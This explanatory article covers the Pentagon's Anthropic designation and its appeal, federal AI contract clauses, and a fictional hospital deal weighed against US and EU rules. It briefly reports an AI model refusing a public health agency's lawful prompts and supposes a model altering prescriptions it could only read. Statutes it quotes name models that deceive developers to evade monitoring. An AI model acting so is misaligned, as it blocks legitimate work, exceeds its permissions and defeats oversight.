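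In one such incident in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude model and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The incident is a weak example of a supplier obstructing a customer, but it does show that training can unintentionally stop lawful government work. The majority worried about the same thing happening in combat. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

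The majority's reading is too broad. It could apply to every major lab, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. According to the National Law Review, the government could now designate a software company because it can push out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. OpenAI's agreement also looks exposed, because the company can update its classifiers whenever it wants, which is closer to manipulating a working system than anything Anthropic could do to Claude Gov. OpenAI is safe from designation only as long as the department is happy with the arrangement.

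The Act also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude. If avoiding the work of such a review is a good enough reason to reject a less intrusive measure, this requirement won't stop many designations.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave it contracts, and that talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic finally refused the "all lawful uses" term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this passage. On the same point, Lin said that Anthropic's restrictions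 had also been in place for two years without trouble, and that nobody had called the company a risk until the argument became public.

The dates don't show whether the department was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its speech, because Amodei's final refusal and his public criticism were the same statement. The answer depends on whether the department would have blacklisted a company that refused quietly. Lin required the government to prove that it would have, which it couldn't, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the designation, which in his view it hadn't. Because the evidence was mixed, this difference in the burden of proof probably explains much of their disagreement.

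Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. She didn't need to decide the free speech question, because she thought the statute gave Hegseth no power to act.

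Her reading fits a law about supply chain attacks better. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, when an older law already said "an adversary", and presumably chose the different wording deliberately.

The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The ban covers anything contractors use "as part of the performance of the contract", and it is unclear whether that includes a payroll program that uses Claude. Some contractors may remove Claude everywhere to be safe, in which case the designation would achieve part of what Hegseth had no legal power to order.

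CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, complains of the same uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying that contractors can't easily tell which of their product features might now count as a risk.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

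The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, given how many products the majority's definition could cover. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a brief supporting the government that uses Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI against the company.

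The September ruling stands until the D.C. Circuit's other judges act. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings in favor of the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a ready argument.

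Michael described the dispute more broadly on CNBC the same day, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. According to Lin's order, Anthropic had given up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Michael may have been referring to earlier terms, or he may interpret the limit on autonomous warfare very broadly. If the two sides still disagree about what Anthropic refused, the contract drafts needed definitions more than further argument about principle.

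### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, had made Claude Gov available to all three branches in August 2025. It suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform within hours of Trump's order. In March 2026 it proposed a standard AI clause for its contracts. The draft would have given the government a broad licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. This would have extended the military's demand to civilian purchases, including those where an agency might want a model only to answer questions about benefits.

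GSA pulled back the broad licence when it revised the draft in June, which leaves a lab more room to keep its standard usage policy in a civilian contract. An individual agency can still ask for the broad licence. Neither draft binds a supplier until GSA adopts it or an agency writes it into a contract.

Even the March wording might have given agencies less than it seemed to, because a licence stops the lab from objecting to uses its policy forbids but doesn't make the model answer. A broader licence wouldn't have helped the public health agency whose prompts Claude refused in 2025, because the agency needed a model suited to its work. An agency with that problem should ask the lab for a list of what the model will refuse, test the model on real tasks before signing, and agree with the lab on how quickly it must fix a mistaken refusal.

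## One deal reviewed under the rules of late 2026

In December 2026, a hospital group with sites in California, New York and Germany calls the sales team of a large American lab. It wants a customised model to draft discharge letters, which summarise a hospital stay for patients and their family doctors. It offers 400,000 patient records for training in exchange for a 15% discount, and proposes a joint paper about the results. The example uses real laws, but the hospital group, the lab and all the figures about them are fictional.

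### The first call

The salesperson asks for one approval for the whole package, but the reviewer splits it into ordinary use, training and publication, because each could go wrong in a different way. A doctor can correct a bad letter, but the lab can't easily remove a patient's record from a model trained on it, and a misleading paper could lead other hospitals to buy a tool that doesn't work.

The reviewer also asks who owns the hospital group and who stands to gain from the deal. The group sends an ownership chart, which raises no concerns, and a declaration of interests from each negotiator. The group's research director, who proposed the partnership, owns $40,000 of the lab's shares. The lab agrees to continue if someone else at the hospital chooses the supplier and the director doesn't help judge the model's work. A clause requires both sides to report new interests within 14 days.

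The contract would run for two years from 15 January 2027. Several laws will start to apply during that time, so the reviewer has to check the rules for the whole term.

### Letters that a doctor signs

For ordinary use, the reviewer wants to know how often a dangerous mistake would reach a patient. The lab asks for a test on 500 past cases, in which two doctors look for serious errors such as a wrong dose. They find four such errors in 450 English letters (0.9%) and two in 50 German ones (4%). The German sample is too small to rely on, because two errors in 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

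A doctor will check every draft, but a tired doctor may sign without reading. The hospital therefore plants known errors in practice drafts, and its doctors catch 80% of them. If the American sites send 2,000 letters a week, the model would make about 18 serious errors and about four would get past the doctors. Doctors also make mistakes without the model, so the reviewer asks for 500 letters that doctors wrote without it. Six contain serious errors, and at that rate there would be 24 a week. The model looks better on these figures, though doctors were probably more alert in the exercise than they would be at the end of a night shift.

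The lab accepts this request with conditions. The American sites can start in January, but the German sites must wait for a test on 500 German letters. The contract limits the model to drafting discharge letters. It also requires a doctor to sign each letter and the hospital to repeat the planted-error exercise every three months. If doctors catch fewer than 70% of the errors, the lab may pause the service.

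The hospital's own IT staff will build the model into its records software, so the EU's AI Act applies at the German site. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a supplier of a general-purpose model to give technical documentation to companies that intend to build on it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include a general description of the model and its maximum input size. That limit matters here because a long hospital stay can produce hundreds of pages of notes.

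These duties are already in force, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Commission can now fine suppliers that breach them. The lab therefore attaches the documentation to the contract and promises to update it with each change to the model.

### The 400,000 records

The hospital has offered complete records, and the lab's research team wants to train its general models on them. The reviewer asks which of these records the letter-writing tool needs, a question nobody answered before the Royal Free transfer. The hospital must also provide the notices and consent forms its patients received.

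HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally lets a hospital share identifiable records with a supplier that processes them on its behalf, but the supplier can't normally use them for its own purposes without the patients' written permission. The discount makes the problem worse, because HIPAA also restricts the sale of records and a price cut may count as payment. German data protection law gives health data special protection, so the lab would probably need the patients' explicit consent, but the German forms mention only treatment.

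The lab refuses the 400,000 records and removes the discount from the draft contract. It offers to train a separate version of the model for the hospital on de-identified American discharge letters. HIPAA doesn't cover records once the hospital has removed a set list of identifiers, or once an expert has determined that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

To decide how many letters to use, the lab trains trial versions inside the hospital's cloud account. With 5,000 letters, doctors accept 61% of the drafts without changes. The figure rises to 72% with 10,000 letters and 73% with 20,000, so the lab chooses 10,000, which is 2.5% of the number of records the hospital offered.

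Using fewer letters also limits the damage if de-identification fails. Software can delete names and dates of birth but miss an identifying detail such as "the mayor's wife, who fell from the ferry". If it misses one such detail in every 1,000 documents, 10,000 letters would expose about ten patients, while 400,000 records would expose about 400.

Under the contract, the lab may not try to identify anyone, combine the letters with other data, or use them for another model. The provenance record lists each batch and the person who approved it.

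No German records go into training, but the hospital may use some to test whether the drafts are worse for particular ethnic groups. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 widened who may process sensitive data to find and correct bias, from providers of high-risk systems to companies that provide or use AI systems generally. The processing must be strictly necessary, so the hospital has to try anonymised letters first. It runs the test on its own servers and sends the lab only the totals.

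### The joint paper

A paper with good results would help the lab sell to other hospitals, so the reviewer asks what would happen if the results were poor. The hospital sends its ethics board's decision and a study plan written before the main results are known. The plan includes the German test but calls for reporting only the average for all sites. Most of the letters are in English, so that average could hide a weak German result.

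The lab agrees to the paper if it gives results for each language and counts the errors that doctors missed. The lab has 30 days to ask for the removal of confidential details, but it can't veto the findings. After the 30 days, the hospital may publish. The paper must name the lab as the supplier, state who paid for the study and disclose the research director's shares.

### A new request in June

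In June 2027 the German emergency department asks to use the model to rank waiting patients by urgency. Nobody has tested the model for this use, and a bad ranking could keep a patient with a heart attack waiting. The hospital's managers see the change as a small extension because the software is already running.

The AI Act also treats the two uses differently. A tool that drafts letters for a doctor to sign is probably not high-risk, but the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. The hospital would then take on duties that normally fall on the company that made the system.

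It would also need a written agreement with the lab. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, explains that the agreement must cover the information and capabilities a provider needs from its suppliers to comply with the Act. For triage, these might include test results for patients who can't describe their symptoms, and advance notice of changes to the model.

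These high-risk rules apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. As The Legal 500 notes, a system already in service before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The hospital could therefore try to avoid the rules by launching in November 2027, but that would be risky because a later update from the lab might count as a significant change. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities, so the reviewer would have to check whether the German site is publicly owned.

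The lab won't allow triage under this contract, because a patient who arrives in November needs the same protection as one who arrives in December. The lab offers instead a study on past cases, where the rankings don't affect anyone's treatment. If the results are good, the hospital can apply again, and the parties will sign the written terms before launch even if the law doesn't require them yet.

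### How fast the hospital must report an incident

California, New York and Illinois require labs to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in nearly the same words. It means one of the following:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the weights of a frontier model without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
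- outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

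Most hospital errors fall outside this definition. A wrong dose in a discharge letter could kill a patient without being a critical safety incident. A leak of all 400,000 records wouldn't count either, unless it was part of something much worse. If the contract required the hospital to report only what the statutes cover, the lab would miss the failures it is most likely to cause.

The deadlines also differ. The table draws on *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of that law, and on the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois details come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary.

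| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The lab discovers the incident | The lab determines that one has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | The lab learns enough for a reasonable belief |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
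| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, the law's general start date |

In all three states, a lab that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A lab would be unwise to start New York's 72-hour count only at a formal determination, even if the wording tempts it to, because it will usually have had enough facts for a reasonable belief some time earlier. California doesn't define "discovering", which leaves more room for argument.

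The lab should plan to report incidents at every site within New York's 72-hour deadline, even in California, where state law allows 15 days. New York's duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models, and the reporting section doesn't limit it to injuries in New York.

Suppose that at 8 a.m. on a Monday, a pharmacist in California finds that the model has changed live prescriptions it had permission only to read. One patient has been injured. The incident might count as a loss of control, a term that none of the three states defines.

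The hospital investigates for three days and tells the lab at 8 a.m. on Thursday. New York's reporting period depends on what the lab knows, so it starts on Thursday and ends on Sunday. The lab could tell the authorities about the problem six days after the pharmacist found it without missing a deadline, and in the meantime the same fault might be changing prescriptions elsewhere.

Suppose one of the lab's engineers, working at the hospital, heard about the injury on Monday. A company normally can't claim ignorance of something its employee learned at work, so the 72 hours would probably run out on Thursday morning, just as the hospital's notice arrived.

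These examples show that the contract needs its own deadline, which the reviewer can find by subtracting the time the lab needs:

hospital's time = legal deadline − investigation − decision − safety margin

The lab estimates that it needs 24 hours to examine its logs and 12 for safety staff and lawyers to decide, and it keeps a margin of 12. That leaves the hospital 72 − 24 − 12 − 12 = 24 hours. If someone is in immediate danger, the lab can examine its logs in 8 hours, decide in 4 and keep a margin of 8. The hospital then has 24 − 8 − 4 − 8 = 4 hours.

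The clause requires the hospital to phone within four hours if the model may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or could soon do so. The hospital must report other unauthorised actions in writing within 24 hours. Both periods start when a staff member first suspects the problem, because a later start would reward a slow investigation. These deadlines are realistic because the first report to the state can be brief, and the lab may amend it later.

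Errors that a doctor catches before signing go into a weekly log. The drafts contain about 18 serious errors a week, most of which doctors correct. If every mistake required a call within four hours, the lab would get so many calls that staff would soon stop treating them as urgent.

Customisation could complicate the lab's own report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor as saying that a lab reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated company could describe the limits of its knowledge. The law's reporting section does not include this. In any case, the lab customised this model itself, so it needs a right to the hospital's logs more than it needs permission to report limited knowledge.

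The hospital has its own duties to patients and health regulators, and under the contract it never needs the lab's permission to report. If the lab loses patient data, the lab must tell the hospital within 24 hours.

### What an outside auditor could check

Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, if that is later. According to Levi and colleagues, the requirement applies to developers of frontier models whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. The hospital has no site in Illinois, but the audit is of the lab, so auditors could still examine the hospital's file.

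Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit covers the law's requirements for the framework, which is the lab's published plan for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor could use the hospital's file to check how the lab follows parts of that plan.

The lab must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a substantially modified frontier model, and its framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Training on 10,000 letters probably isn't a substantial modification, but the file should record who decided this and why. The auditor could also test the incident clause by calling the emergency number at 3 a.m.

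The auditor would have little reason to check the patients' consent, the error rate in the letters or the joint paper, because these have almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A lab could therefore pass its Illinois audit even if it had mishandled every record in this deal.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the text the governor signed, gives more detail about access. Auditors would see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The lab could require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid copying. Neither the lab nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. A lab might argue that a hospital contract isn't reasonably necessary, so it would help if the framework named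 partnership reviews as one of its controls.

After the audit, the lab has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. A first violation, such as skipping the audit, carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each later violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million.

Some labs should have an external auditor sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

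Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by then.

If the fictional lab had made the same commitments, it would have an auditor in place before the hospital contract began, a year ahead of the Illinois requirement. The companies promised controls to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", which is directly relevant to the changed prescriptions. The contract allows the model only to read prescriptions, and an auditor could check that limit against the log of what the model did. But the Accord creates no legal duty, and a lab that missed a date would be more likely to face embarrassment than a penalty.

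An auditor also has to find the right file. If the lab has 10,000 business contracts and the auditor picks 50 at random, the hospital's contract has a 0.5% chance of being picked. The lab should sort its contracts by risk so that the auditor can pick more from the groups where a mistake could hurt someone.

In its general guidance on corporate due diligence, published in 2018, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, said that companies should help to put right the harm they cause, as well as find, prevent, track and disclose harm. These audits largely miss the duty to put harm right. The reviewer had covered who reports an injury but not who helps the patient. A further clause requires the hospital to tell the patient what happened and the lab to hand over the relevant logs. The two companies pay for corrective treatment first and work out their shares afterwards.

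### Ending the contract

In October 2028 the hospital decides not to renew. The reviewer asks what each side still holds and whether patients depend on any of it. The hospital lists the departments that use the model, and the lab lists every copy of the letters and of the customised version.

Deletion is easier here than in most training deals because the lab built that version without changing the main model's weights. It trained a small add-on instead, an extra set of weights that adjusts the model's output. The 10,000 letters affected only the add-on, so the lab can delete the letters and the add-on and keep selling the main model.

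The deletion clause makes exceptions for records the lab must keep by law. The Illinois law requires the lab to keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. If the lab redacts information from its published safety documents, California requires it to keep that information for five years. The reviewer removes patients' details from the file so that they aren't kept under these exceptions.

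The service continues until 14 January 2029, which gives the hospital about three months to move to another tool or go back to writing letters by hand. On the last day the lab closes the hospital's accounts and removes the model's access to the records system. Within 30 days a senior manager certifies the deletion in writing, with the list of copies attached.
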